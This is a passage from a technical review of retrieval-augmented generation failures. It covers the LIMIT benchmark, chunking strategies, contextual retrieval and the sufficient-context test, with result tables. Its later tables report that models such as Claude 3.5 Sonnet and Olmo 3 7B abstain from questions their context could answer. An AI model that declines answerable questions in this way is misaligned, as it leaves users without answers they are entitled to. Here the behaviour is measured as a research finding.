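LIMIT turns the pairs into plain English. Each of its 50,000 documents is a profile of an invented person that lists fewer than 50 things the person likes, such as quokkas or apples. Each of the 1,000 questions asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two profiles are correct. Weller and colleagues drew all the correct answers from 46 profiles, which form 1,035 pairs, and gave nearly every pair its own question. A small version of the dataset contains only those 46 profiles.

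The table gives recall in percent. Weller and colleagues varied the dimension by truncating each embedding. Not every model was trained for truncation, so the scores at small dimensions are probably too low for some of them.

| Model | Full LIMIT, recall@100, 32 dimensions | 512 | 1,024 | Largest size | Small LIMIT, recall@2, largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 0.1 | 5.4 | 12.8 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
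| GritLM | 0.8 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | 0.0 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 0.5 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 1.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | – | – | – | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | – | – | – | 93.6 | 97.8 |

The best single-vector model missed more than 80% of the relevant profiles even when it returned 100 results. On the small version, which has 46 profiles, the models do better than random picks, which would give a recall@2 of about 4%, but none comes close to solving the test. Of the six models, Qwen3 Embedding scored highest on BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, and second-lowest on LIMIT.

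BM25 does well because it has, in effect, one dimension for each word in the vocabulary, and the word "quokkas" appears in both the question and the right profiles. A multi-vector model keeps one vector for each token. To score a document, it finds the most similar vector in the document for each of the question's vectors and adds up these similarities. The vector for "quokkas" can then match its counterpart in a profile without interference from the 47 other things the person likes.

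The difficulty disappears when a model reads the question and the profiles together. When Weller and colleagues put all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions into one prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly. That approach does not scale to 50,000 profiles, and a reranker cannot recover profiles that the first search misses.

### What causes the failure

Weller and colleagues attribute the low scores to embedding dimension, and scores rise with dimension in almost every row. But their optimiser fitted the 46 profiles into 12 dimensions, while models with 4,096 dimensions fail on them. They acknowledge that this suggests the models have other weaknesses as well.

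S and colleagues analyse an idealised embedding that helps separate the causes. Each item has a random direction, and a profile's embedding is the sum of its 48 items' directions, scaled to length 1. A question about one item then has an average similarity of 1/√48, or 0.14, with a profile that lists the item and 0 with any other profile. Chance variation around both averages is about 1/√d for an embedding with d dimensions, which is 0.06 at 256 dimensions and 0.03 at 1,024. Under these assumptions, recall@100 on LIMIT would be roughly 28% at 256 dimensions and 96% at 1,024. Real models at 1,024 dimensions reach only 3% to 13%.

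One reason is that real models do not give items independent directions. In the smallest Qwen3 embedding model, which has 1,024 dimensions, the embeddings of "black tea" and "iced tea" are 33 degrees apart, and those of "feta cheese" and "wrestling" are 62 degrees apart. Random directions in that many dimensions would be nearly 90 degrees apart. S and colleagues then replaced the items with dissimilar words that each form a single token. Recall@10 for the Qwen3 model rose only from 1% to 3%, while recall@2 for the multi-vector GTE-ModernColBERT rose from 27% to 97%. Overlapping words therefore explain most of the multi-vector model's errors but few of the single-vector model's.

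The format of the documents may matter too. S and colleagues argue that long lists of unrelated likes are rare in ordinary text, so models have probably had little training on similar documents.

### How far the pairings resemble real questions

A fair objection to LIMIT is that few collections need every pair of documents to be retrievable. In LIMIT, each query shares a correct document with about 85 others. Weller and colleagues measure this by summing each query's overlap in correct documents with every other query. The average is 28.5 for LIMIT, compared with 0 for Natural Questions and 0.1 for HotpotQA, two common question-answering datasets, and 0.6 for FollowIR Core17, whose queries include detailed instructions about what counts as relevant. Ordinary fact lookup therefore requires very few of the combinations that LIMIT tests.

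Some real collections may come closer to the LIMIT test. The technology news site VentureBeat gives the example of using a piece of changed code to search proposed changes to a program, where almost any two proposals may share some piece. Queries that combine conditions also connect documents that otherwise have nothing in common.

Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, built a shopping benchmark called ANDOR around such queries. In each query, a shopper lists seven to nine requirements and accepts several values for each, such as black, cream or brown for the colour. A product must satisfy every requirement, and exactly two of the 50,000 products do.

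Agarwal and colleagues also prove that for a family of tasks with this logical structure, the dimension of a single vector must grow exponentially with the number of requirements, while multi-vector representations grow only polynomially. Even with two requirements, the construction in the proof uses about 772 million vectors per document, and ANDOR is not the task in the proof, so the practical evidence has to come from the benchmark scores.

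Multi-vector embeddings retrieve fairly well. The embedding model Jina v4 can output either one vector or many, so the two can be compared using the same network and training. After further training on ANDOR, the multi-vector output found about twice as many of the right products in its top two results as the single vector did, and 62% more in its top 100.

### What fine-tuning changes

If models fail on LIMIT because its text is unfamiliar, fine-tuning them (training them further) on similar text should fix the problem. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned an embedding model on LIMIT-style questions about items that do not appear in the test, and recall@10 reached at most 2.8%. When they trained it on the test questions, recall@10 rose above 98% even at 32 dimensions. They concluded that the unfamiliar style of text did not cause the failure.

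S and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion after fine-tuning the small Qwen3 model, which raised recall@10 from 1% to 40% and recall@100 from 3% to 100%. These figures probably overstate what the model learned. Only 46 profiles are ever correct answers in LIMIT, so a model could score well by learning to rank those 46 first, whatever the question. If it ordered them at random, recall would be 4% at 2, 22% at 10 and 100% at 50. In one test, S and colleagues trained on 800 of the 1,000 questions and tested on the other 200, and recall at the same cutoffs was 5%, 18% and 100%.

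Their training set with newly generated profiles avoids this shortcut because a different set of 46 profiles is correct. A model fine-tuned on it reached a recall@10 of 39% and a recall@100 of 86% on the original LIMIT, so fine-tuning does help. But the training set used words from the test's questions. When they trained a model on LIMIT and tested it on the version with single-token items, it found none of the right profiles in its top 100. The two groups' results are compatible if a single-vector model mostly learns to handle particular words, not the general task of finding one item in a list.

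Training on LIMIT also made the model worse at ordinary search. Its recall@100 on MS MARCO, a large set of web search questions, fell from 63% to 38%. Fine-tuning brought the multi-vector model to 100% recall@2 on LIMIT and 99.9% on the version with new items, while its recall@100 on MS MARCO fell only from 83% to 82%.

### Newer models, hybrid search and agents

Newer single-vector models still score poorly on LIMIT. In *Beyond the Limit*, the search company Mixedbread reports recall@100 on the full dataset of 9.0% for Voyage 4 Large, 6.9% for the March 2026 version of Gemini Embedding 2 and 5.7% for Cohere Embed 4. Mixedbread's own model, Wholembed v3, reaches 98.0%. The company has a commercial interest in these results, but its figures for single-vector models fall within the range that Weller and colleagues found. *No More K-means* (2026) also reports a recall@100 of 98.1% for a multi-vector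 method that stores its vectors in a sparse form.

Multi-vector search needs more storage and computation than single-vector search. *NeoMME* (2026) notes that the storage grows with the number of tokens in the collection, and that comparing sets of vectors takes more computation than comparing two single vectors.

Hybrid search should recover most of the loss on LIMIT, although Weller and colleagues left that test to later work. Suppose BM25 ranks the two right profiles first and second, embedding search returns 20 wrong ones, and the two lists have no document in common. DeclineCraft's merging formula would then put the two right profiles in the top four, along with embedding search's top two results. A system that passes five chunks to the model would deliver both facts, but one that passes two might deliver only one. The benefit comes entirely from BM25, so it disappears when the question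 and the document use different words.

An agent, a model that decides what to search for and when to stop, can also search repeatedly. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compares one BM25 search with an agent that can call BM25 many times, using the same 150 questions. On the full collection, the agent scored 69.4 and the single search scored 54.8, but the agent used about 101,000 tokens per question instead of 5,800. An agent that looked through the raw files, without a ranked search of all of them, scored 32.5 points lower than the agent with BM25, so repeated searching helps most when each search can rank the whole collection.

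An agent can also read further down the list. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), retrieving more results per search raised the recall of evidence by 25.3%, and tuning BM25's settings raised it by 11.1%. Neither study used LIMIT. On LIMIT, an agent with only a single-vector search would gain little from reading further, because most of the right profiles rank below 100th. Giving the agent a keyword search would be a much easier fix.

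### When the wording differs or relevance takes reasoning

Most ranking errors have more ordinary causes than the number of possible pairs, such as vocabulary mismatch, where the question and the document describe the same thing in different words. Weller and colleagues tested this by replacing the items in the small LIMIT profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", and leaving the questions unchanged. BM25's score fell by more than 89%, which put it below most single-vector models, and Qwen3 Embedding's fell by 38.9%. Embedding search exists largely to handle such mismatches, but it can still fail at them, as it did with "chemoprevention" in Levy and colleagues' aspirin example.

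In other cases, no rewording would make the question resemble its answer. BRIGHT, a benchmark from 2024, contains 1,384 real queries of this kind on subjects such as biology, economics, mathematics and programming. One of its tasks gives a programming problem and asks for others that use the same technique, such as dynamic programming, even if their stories have nothing in common. According to *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), annotators for the Stack Exchange questions followed the links in good answers and used passages from the linked pages as the gold evidence. They then added pages on the same topic that do not help answer the question.

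The usual score is nDCG@10, which counts relevant documents in the top ten and gives more weight to those ranked higher. If a question has one relevant document, the score is 100 when that document ranks first, 50 when it ranks third and 29 when it ranks tenth.

*MM-BRIGHT* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind that also covers images, shows that such searches remain hard. In one of its settings, BM25 scores 3.0 on physics questions, 1.0 on mathematics and 3.3 on questions about the business software Salesforce. The general embedding model E5 scores 14.7, 15.5 and 27.7 on the same three subjects. Models trained specifically for reasoning-heavy search do better, with best scores of 17.9, 29.1 and 51.2.

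Comparing search methods on the same failed question helps distinguish these causes. If BM25 finds the passage and embedding search does not, the wording matches and the embedding is at fault, as on LIMIT. If embedding search finds it and BM25 does not, the question and passage probably use different words. If both miss it, but a model that reads the question and passage together rates the passage as relevant, finding the connection probably requires reasoning. This comparison does not show whether a larger embedding or better training would have fixed an embedding error. On LIMIT, the evidence favours changing the search method over either.

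## Granularity mismatches: documents cut too large, too small or out of context

A LIMIT profile is hard to find partly because one embedding has to represent 48 items. Developers can reduce how much each embedding represents by cutting documents into smaller chunks, but a smaller chunk holds less of the answer and less of the text around it. A search method that works on well-cut text can therefore miss a fact because of where the document was cut. The same tradeoff applies to how much a memory system puts in one record.

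### How a cut hides a fact

A large chunk's embedding blends its topics, so it matches a question about any one of them less closely. Suppose a chunk covers n unrelated topics equally, and its embedding is the average of n topic embeddings, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The average has length 1/√n and a dot product of 1/n with each topic embedding, so its cosine similarity to each is 1/√n. A chunk on four topics therefore scores 0.5 against a question that matches one of them exactly. A chunk from another document that covers a single related topic and scores 0.6 would rank higher, even though it doesn't contain the answer.

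Real documents rarely mix wholly unrelated topics, but *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) proves that the average of a text's sentence embeddings moves away from those sentences as they become more diverse. It reports the same pattern in real embedding models that read the whole text at once instead of simply averaging its sentences. Length alone does much less harm than mixed content. *SkillRep* (2026), a study of search over agent skills (instructions that an AI agent can load for a task), padded documents with extra sections and measured MRR@10, which is 100 points for a search that ranks the right document first, 50 if it ranks second and 0 if it ranks below tenth. With one embedding per document, adding sections from other skills lowered the score by up to 9.68 points, while adding copies of the document's own text lowered it by at most 1.38.

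A chunk that is too small can omit part of the answer. Leung and colleagues asked their pipeline which platform Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019. The chunk boundary fell just after the sentence that described the platform as an online booking platform, so the retrieved chunk began with the launch of "this user-friendly platform", and the model replied that the platform was not specified. Small chunks can also hurt ranking. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) describes answers spread across several fragments, none of which scores highly alone.

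Cutting a document can also separate a passage from the name it refers to. Another of Leung and colleagues' questions was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The document explains that "the country" faces the Pacific Ocean, where 60% of the world's typhoons form. The chunk with that sentence never names the Philippines, so the search scored it low. The search instead returned a chunk that attributes the Philippines' risk of natural disasters to its location, and the model gave a vague answer about location, climate and topography.

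Larger chunks would probably have helped with both the booking platform and the typhoons, but they make blurring worse.

### Cutting where the topic changes

If mixed topics cause the blurring, cutting at each change of topic should reduce it. Semantic chunking is based on this idea and uses embeddings to decide where to cut. *Is Semantic Chunking Worth the Computational Cost?* (Qu, Bao and Tu, 2024) compared two versions of it against chunks with a fixed number of sentences. The breakpoint version starts a new chunk when the distance between neighbouring sentences passes a threshold. The clustering version groups similar sentences even if they are not adjacent.

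The first experiment checked whether the top five chunks came from the right documents, using 100 questions from each of ten datasets. The documents in six of the datasets were too short to need cutting, so Qu and colleagues stitched them into documents of about 100 sentences. Results were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. On two stitched datasets, the breakpoint version scored 81.9 and 63.9, against 69.5 and 43.8 for fixed-size chunks. On the other four stitched datasets, the better semantic method led by about three points or less. Fixed-size chunks scored highest on all four datasets with natural documents, by 0.2 to 3.2 points.

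Stitched documents jump between unrelated subjects, much as the 1/√n formula assumes. The breakpoint version mainly had to find where the texts were joined. Natural documents change subject more gradually, so semantic chunking helps less.

The second experiment counted how many of the known evidence sentences appeared in the retrieved chunks. Fixed-size chunks came first on three of the five datasets of natural documents and trailed by at most 1.6 points on the other two. When GPT-4o-mini answered questions from the retrieved chunks, its quality scores differed by at most 0.01 between chunking methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. The methods often retrieved the same evidence sentences. Changing the embedding model made a larger difference, with the best of three models scoring 7.4% higher on average than the second-best.

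Qu and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on each dataset using the same scores they reported, which favours methods with more settings to try. The breakpoint version had 30 and fixed-size chunking had 18, so the tuning probably didn't cause the good results for fixed-size chunks.

### Chunk size and the amount of text

Bhat, Rudat and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval*, split documents from six question-answering datasets into non-overlapping chunks of 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens and searched them with two embedding models, Stella and Snowflake. They kept only questions whose answer appears exactly once in the document, and judged the results by matching the answer string.

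At a fixed k, larger chunks put more text in the prompt, which confounds comparisons between chunk sizes. A 1,024-token chunk holds sixteen times as much text as a 64-token chunk, so it is more likely to include the answer, and it competes with a sixteenth as many other chunks. Bhat and colleagues give recall for one to five chunks, so sizes can be compared at the same total length. The last three columns of the table all describe 1,024 tokens of text. The figures are recall in percent with Stella.

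| Dataset | Average answer, tokens | One chunk of 64 | One chunk of 1,024 | Two chunks of 512 | Four chunks of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (Wikipedia facts) | 4 | 64 | 39 | 65 | 82 |
| NewsQA (news) | 5 | 38 | 52 | 79 | 87 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 7 | 17 | 35 | 55 | 68 |
| COVID-QA (biomedical papers) | 11 | 52 | 31 | 56 | 71 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 13 | 4 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
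| TechQA (technical support) | 47 | 5 | 62 | 75 | 67 |

When only one chunk was retrieved, 1,024-token chunks beat 64-token chunks on four of the six datasets. Bhat and colleagues concluded from such figures that datasets like NarrativeQA need large chunks. But when the total length retrieved was the same, four 256-token chunks beat one 1,024-token chunk on every dataset, and beat two 512-token chunks on all but TechQA. The pattern with Snowflake was the same except on TechQA, where four 256-token chunks (68%) also fell behind one 1,024-token chunk (72%). Most of the apparent advantage of very large chunks therefore came from retrieving more text.

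TechQA is an exception. With Stella and a total of 256 tokens, four 64-token chunks contained the answer 14% of the time, while one 256-token chunk contained it 40% of the time. Much of this loss probably happened when the documents were cut, before the search. A 47-token answer that starts at a random point fits inside a single 64-token chunk only 28% of the time (18 of 64 starting positions), so most answers would be split between chunks.

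The paper's abstract also says that Stella benefits from larger chunks and Snowflake from smaller ones, but the paper's results contradict this. When only the top-ranked chunk counts, Snowflake does best with 1,024-token chunks on five of the six datasets, while Stella does best with them on two.

Other studies control the amount of retrieved text. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani and Moslonka, 2026) tested chunks of 50 to 500 tokens on Natural Questions, adding them in rank order until the prompt reached a fixed budget. Larger chunks made the model decline to answer more often, because fewer separate passages fitted. The best size depends on the budget. *Practical Code RAG at Scale* (2025) found that, in code completion, chunks of 32 to 64 lines did best in prompts under 4,000 tokens, and chunks of 128 lines or more did best above 8,000.

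*RAGit* (2026) removes the confound in another way. It scores each page by its best chunk and counts pages rather than chunks, so the same parser and search return ten pages whether the index holds whole pages or 512-token chunks. Indexing chunks instead of whole pages raised recall@10 from 67.6% to 71.8% with a small embedding model and from 72.9% to 76.6% with a larger one. The improvement can't come from returning more text, so it is fairly direct evidence of blurring in the whole-page embeddings.

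A common compromise is to search small chunks but give the model larger ones. The system in *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* searches chunks of about 320 tokens, then gives the model the surrounding section, which can be up to 3,500 tokens long. This avoids the imprecise matching that comes with searching large chunks, but it makes the prompt much longer, since five such sections could take up 17,500 tokens.

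### Questions for small chunks, questions for large ones

Small chunks suit questions with a short answer stated in one place, such as those in SQuAD, while larger chunks suit questions that need an explanation, as in technical support. Stepanyan and McDermott (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency*, found a similar division using 250 medical queries from ten sources. A language model chose the more helpful of two passages retrieved at the same rank with different chunk sizes.

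Across all queries, chunk size hardly mattered, and every size from 64 to 2,048 tokens won between 48.4% and 51.6% of its comparisons. But exam questions and other fact-heavy queries did best at 128 tokens and got steadily worse with larger chunks, while scientific queries, many of them titles of research articles, kept improving up to 2,048 tokens.

The comparison gave large chunks an advantage, because the judge received up to sixteen times as much text from a 2,048-token passage as from a 128-token one. Small chunks still did better on the exam questions, which makes that result more convincing than the one for the scientific queries. The extra text might fully explain why large chunks did better on the scientific queries.

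### Storing one fact at a time

The most extreme answer to blurring is to store every fact separately. *Dense X Retrieval* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes searching over propositions. Each proposition states one fact, cannot be split further, and includes the context needed to understand it. For example, a passage about the Leaning Tower of Pisa becomes three propositions, which give the tower's angle before restoration, its current angle and how far its top is displaced. Each one names the tower in full, so the method also addresses lost names.

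Chen and colleagues used a model trained on examples from GPT-4 to split the English Wikipedia into 257 million propositions averaging 11 words, compared with 41 million passages averaging 59. They retrieved propositions but scored the passages they came from, so that the results could be compared with passage search. On average over five question sets, searching by proposition instead of passage raised the share of questions with the answer in the top five passages from 34.3% to 46.3% with SimCSE, an embedding model that had never trained on question-passage pairs. With GTR, which had trained on such pairs, the share rose from 65.2% to 68.0%. The gain was largest for questions about people and things that Wikipedia rarely mentions. With 500 tokens of text retrieved by GTR, Llama 2 answered 41.3% of questions correctly from propositions and 38.5% from passages.

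Later comparisons are less favourable to propositions. In *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested them on six collections from the BEIR benchmark with four newer embedding models. On average, propositions scored 18% to 22% lower than plain paragraphs. The loss was small on SciFact, which asks for evidence about a single scientific claim, and large on ArguAna, which asks for a counterargument. An isolated fact conveys little of an argument, so the difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement with Chen and colleagues. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) again found propositions among the best methods, but they were by far the slowest to produce.

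### Putting the context back

Developers can also keep ordinary chunks and add back the context lost in splitting. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, from September 2024, gives the example of a chunk which says that the company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter. The chunk doesn't name the company or the quarter, so it would not match a question about ACME Corp in the second quarter of 2023. The system gives a language model the whole document and the chunk, and asks for a short explanation of where the chunk belongs. It then adds this explanation, usually 50 to 100 tokens, to the front of the chunk before indexing it.

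Anthropic measured how often the relevant material was missing from the top 20 chunks, averaged over code, fiction and scientific papers:

| Search method | Failed retrievals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 5.7% |
| Embeddings with added context | 3.7% |
| The same, plus BM25 with added context | 2.9% |
| The same, plus a reranker | 1.9% |

Adding context alone accounts for the fall from 5.7% to 3.7%, or 35%. The often-quoted falls of 49% and 67% come from the last two rows, which also add a second search method and a reranker.

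Independent tests have found much smaller gains. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight chunking methods on two collections with three embedding models. On a million Wikipedia documents, the recall@100 of Anthropic's method was within 0.4 percentage points of plain 512-token chunks for all three models. Adding only the document's title, which takes almost no extra computation, did about as well. But Caspari and colleagues counted a document as found if any of its chunks ranked highly. A document could therefore count as found because a neighbouring chunk names the company, even if the chunk with the revenue figure ranked low, so the test may miss the failure that Anthropic's method addresses.

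Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, scored the evidence passages themselves, on 200 Wikipedia articles and 1,585 research papers. They compared fixed-size chunks with chunks cut at section boundaries, both averaging about 250 tokens. On both collections, the section-based chunks with nothing added ranked above fixed-size chunks with Anthropic-style context. Adding the path of section headings improved the section-based chunks further, but where the documents were cut mattered two to four times as much.

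Any added text changes an embedding, so Kuehlkamp and colleagues also ran a placebo test, giving chunks heading paths from other documents. Real headings scored higher than the placebo by 0.010 on the Wikipedia articles and 0.016 on the papers, on a scale from 0 to 1. These small gains show that the content of the headings helps. This study and the one by Caspari and colleagues tested embedding search, whereas Anthropic also added the context to its BM25 index, where a missing company name could matter more.

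Adding context to chunks can also make retrieval worse. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested a method that runs the whole document through the embedding model before dividing it into chunks, so each chunk's embedding reflects the surrounding text. It raised the scores of propositions on the BEIR collections by 16% to 27% on average. When the task was to find a passage within one book, the same method lowered scores by 4% to 53%, depending on the embedding model. The added context helps a search choose between documents, but according to Zhou, Wang and colleagues, it also makes chunks from the same book resemble one another.

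### Telling a bad cut from a ranking error

In both cases the fact is in the store but missing from the top k results. To tell the cases apart, an investigator keeps the search method fixed, cuts the documents differently and checks whether the fact surfaces. If it does, the original chunking caused the failure. The typhoon passage would probably surface once its chunk included the name of the Philippines. Levy and colleagues' aspirin passage probably would not, because it would still use the word "chemoprevention" however it was cut.

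Several precautions make the result easier to interpret:

- The total amount of retrieved text should stay the same, because a longer list or larger chunks could deliver the fact without any improvement in the cut, as may have happened in Leung and colleagues' repair.
- A comparison of cutting points needs chunks of equal average size, as in Kuehlkamp and colleagues' study.
- The test needs many questions. New cuts change the rival chunks too, so a single fact may rise or fall by a few places by chance.

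A cheaper check for blurring needs no new index. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) defines an Evidence Dilution Index for a document that contains the answer:

EDI = (m − s) / (m − a)

Here s is the similarity between the question and the embedding of the whole document, m is the similarity of its best chunk, and a is the average over its chunks. In the four-topic example, the chunk on the right topic scores 1 and the others 0, so m = 1, a = 0.25 and s = 0.5, which gives an EDI of 0.67. An EDI of 0 means the whole document scores as well as its best chunk, and 1 means it scores only as well as the average of its chunks. The index takes the chunks as they are, so it does not detect when a cut has split an answer or removed a name.

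By the re-cutting test, LIMIT's failures are partly granularity mismatches. If each profile were split into 48 chunks, one for each thing the person likes, a single embedding would no longer have to represent the whole list, and embedding search would probably find most of the right people. Re-cutting would not fix the shopping queries in Agarwal and colleagues' ANDOR benchmark, because no chunk with a single attribute could show that a product meets all of a shopper's requirements.

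## Was the retrieved text enough? The sufficient-context test

The re-cutting test works only if the investigator already knows which passage holds the answer, and developers rarely know that for real users' questions. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a test that needs only the question and the text in the prompt. A person or a model judges whether that text is enough to answer the question. If it is and the answer is still wrong, the case is probably a use failure. If the text is not enough, the cause lies earlier in the pipeline. Researchers make the same distinction for agent memory, but they disagree about whether most failures happen before the model uses the text or while it does.

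### What counts as sufficient

Joren and colleagues define a context as sufficient if some answer exists that is plausible given the information in it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. The definition does not require knowing the correct answer, so software can apply it while a system is running, but a context that supports a wrong answer also counts as sufficient.

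Sufficiency is a stricter test than relevance. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, use the example of a question that asks which famous laboratory's room 404 gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage on the causes of 404 errors, such as mistyped addresses, is highly relevant but doesn't help answer the question, whereas a passage that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient.

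Searching for the answer string can accept a context that is insufficient or reject one that is sufficient. The sentence "Bob's mother was born in New York" contains "New York" but does not give Bob's birthplace. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. In slides for a talk on the paper, also titled *Sufficient Context*, Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) ask how many winners of the Nobel Peace Prize died by assassination. The context is a long list of winners with information about each. It does not need to state the total, because a reader can find Martin Luther King Jr., Anwar El-Sadat and Yitzhak Rabin and count them.

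### Checking the labeller against people

Joren and colleagues wanted a language model to do the labelling, so they first labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand and then compared five automatic methods with their own labels. They chose difficult pairs, in which an insufficient context often names the person or thing in the question.

| Method | Needs the reference answer? | Agreement with people |
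|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in the prompt | No | 93.0% |
| FLAMe, a rating model with 24 billion parameters | No | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 87.0% |
| TRUE-NLI, which checks whether the context implies the reference answer | Yes | 82.6% |
| Search for the reference answer's words | Yes | 80.9% |

On the 115 pairs, the best method made eight mistakes and the word search made 22. With so few pairs, the best method's true accuracy on similar questions could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

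Gemini 1.5 Pro then labelled three question sets, with contexts cut to 6,000 tokens. It rated 77.4% of contexts sufficient in FreshQA, which pairs questions about current facts with web pages that people chose. The figure was 44% in HotpotQA, where the context was the top five Wikipedia passages from an embedding search, and 44.6% in MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts. The MuSiQue figure is odd, because Joren and colleagues used only questions that the dataset marks as answerable from the 20 passages supplied with each.

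### What models did with and without enough text

The cleanest results come from the 115 pairs that people labelled, 63 of them sufficient and 52 insufficient. Figures are percentages of each group.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Insufficient: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
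| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 17.5 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

Better search could not have fixed the errors on the left. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave only two wrong answers there but declined seven questions that it could have answered. On the right, every model abstained more often than it answered wrongly. The paper's abstract is more pessimistic, stating that large models often answer wrongly instead of abstaining. This fits Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than GPT-4o.

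The larger question sets, with Gemini's labels, look different. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers with sufficient context, then with insufficient context.

| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
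| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Sufficient context helped every model on every dataset. But the three larger models still correctly answered 33% to 61% of the questions whose context was supposedly insufficient, compared with 10% to 23% on the hand-labelled pairs.

### Right answers without enough text

Joren and colleagues sorted the correct answers that models gave from insufficient context into eight types. Some are lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions or which of two bands has more members. In others, the context supplies one part of the answer and the model's training supplies the rest. For example, one question asks who originally voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context says that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game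 belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. The other types include ambiguous questions that the model happened to read as intended, answers it knew from training, and labelling errors.

Joren and colleagues think knowledge from training explains most of these correct answers. Labelling errors could matter too, especially on MuSiQue, but they would have to be much more common there than on the 115 pairs. At the error rate measured on those pairs, only about one in twenty of the MuSiQue contexts that Gemini labelled insufficient would be sufficient.

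Refusing whenever the retrieved text was labeled insufficient would have lost these correct answers. GPT-4o answered about 71% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, but nearly half of those answers came with insufficient context, so refusing would have cut the share to 37%.

Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence. For Gemini and GPT, they ask the model for its two most likely answers and a probability for each. For Gemma, they sample 20 answers and ask the model five times whether each is correct. A logistic regression, a formula that weighs its inputs to predict a yes-or-no outcome, then estimates the risk of a wrong answer. The system abstains when that risk is above a chosen threshold. They use FLAMe to produce the sufficiency label because it takes less compute to run than Gemini.

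Combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10 percentage points for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using confidence alone. The largest gain, over 10 points, was for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only its safest questions. On MuSiQue, the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight for Gemma, so there was no gain. Training a model to abstain worked worse. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model on MuSiQue, replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know" where the context was insufficient. Abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

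### Newer models

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, tested the labelling prompt on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with closely matched contexts. One example asks when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. Two passages together answer it: one names Bong Joon-ho as the director, and the other gives his birth year as 1969. Replacing the second with a passage about the film's award keeps the text on topic but removes the answer.

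Chen, Hua and Xiao measured how often a method rated the sufficient version above the insufficient one, counting ties as half, so that guessing scores 0.5. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.784 on average over six datasets. Depending on the dataset, it gave both versions the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, so one of the two labels had to be wrong. This suggests that the labeller is less reliable when the two contexts differ by a single fact, although the score is not on the same scale as the 93% agreement with people. Their own small scorer reached 0.837.

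Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, used a similar design to test 39 open models. They paired each question with a sufficient context and a copy in which the key information was altered so that it no longer supports an answer. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Answered without enough context | Abstained with enough context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.1% | 5.7% |
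| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, with step-by-step reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with step-by-step reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

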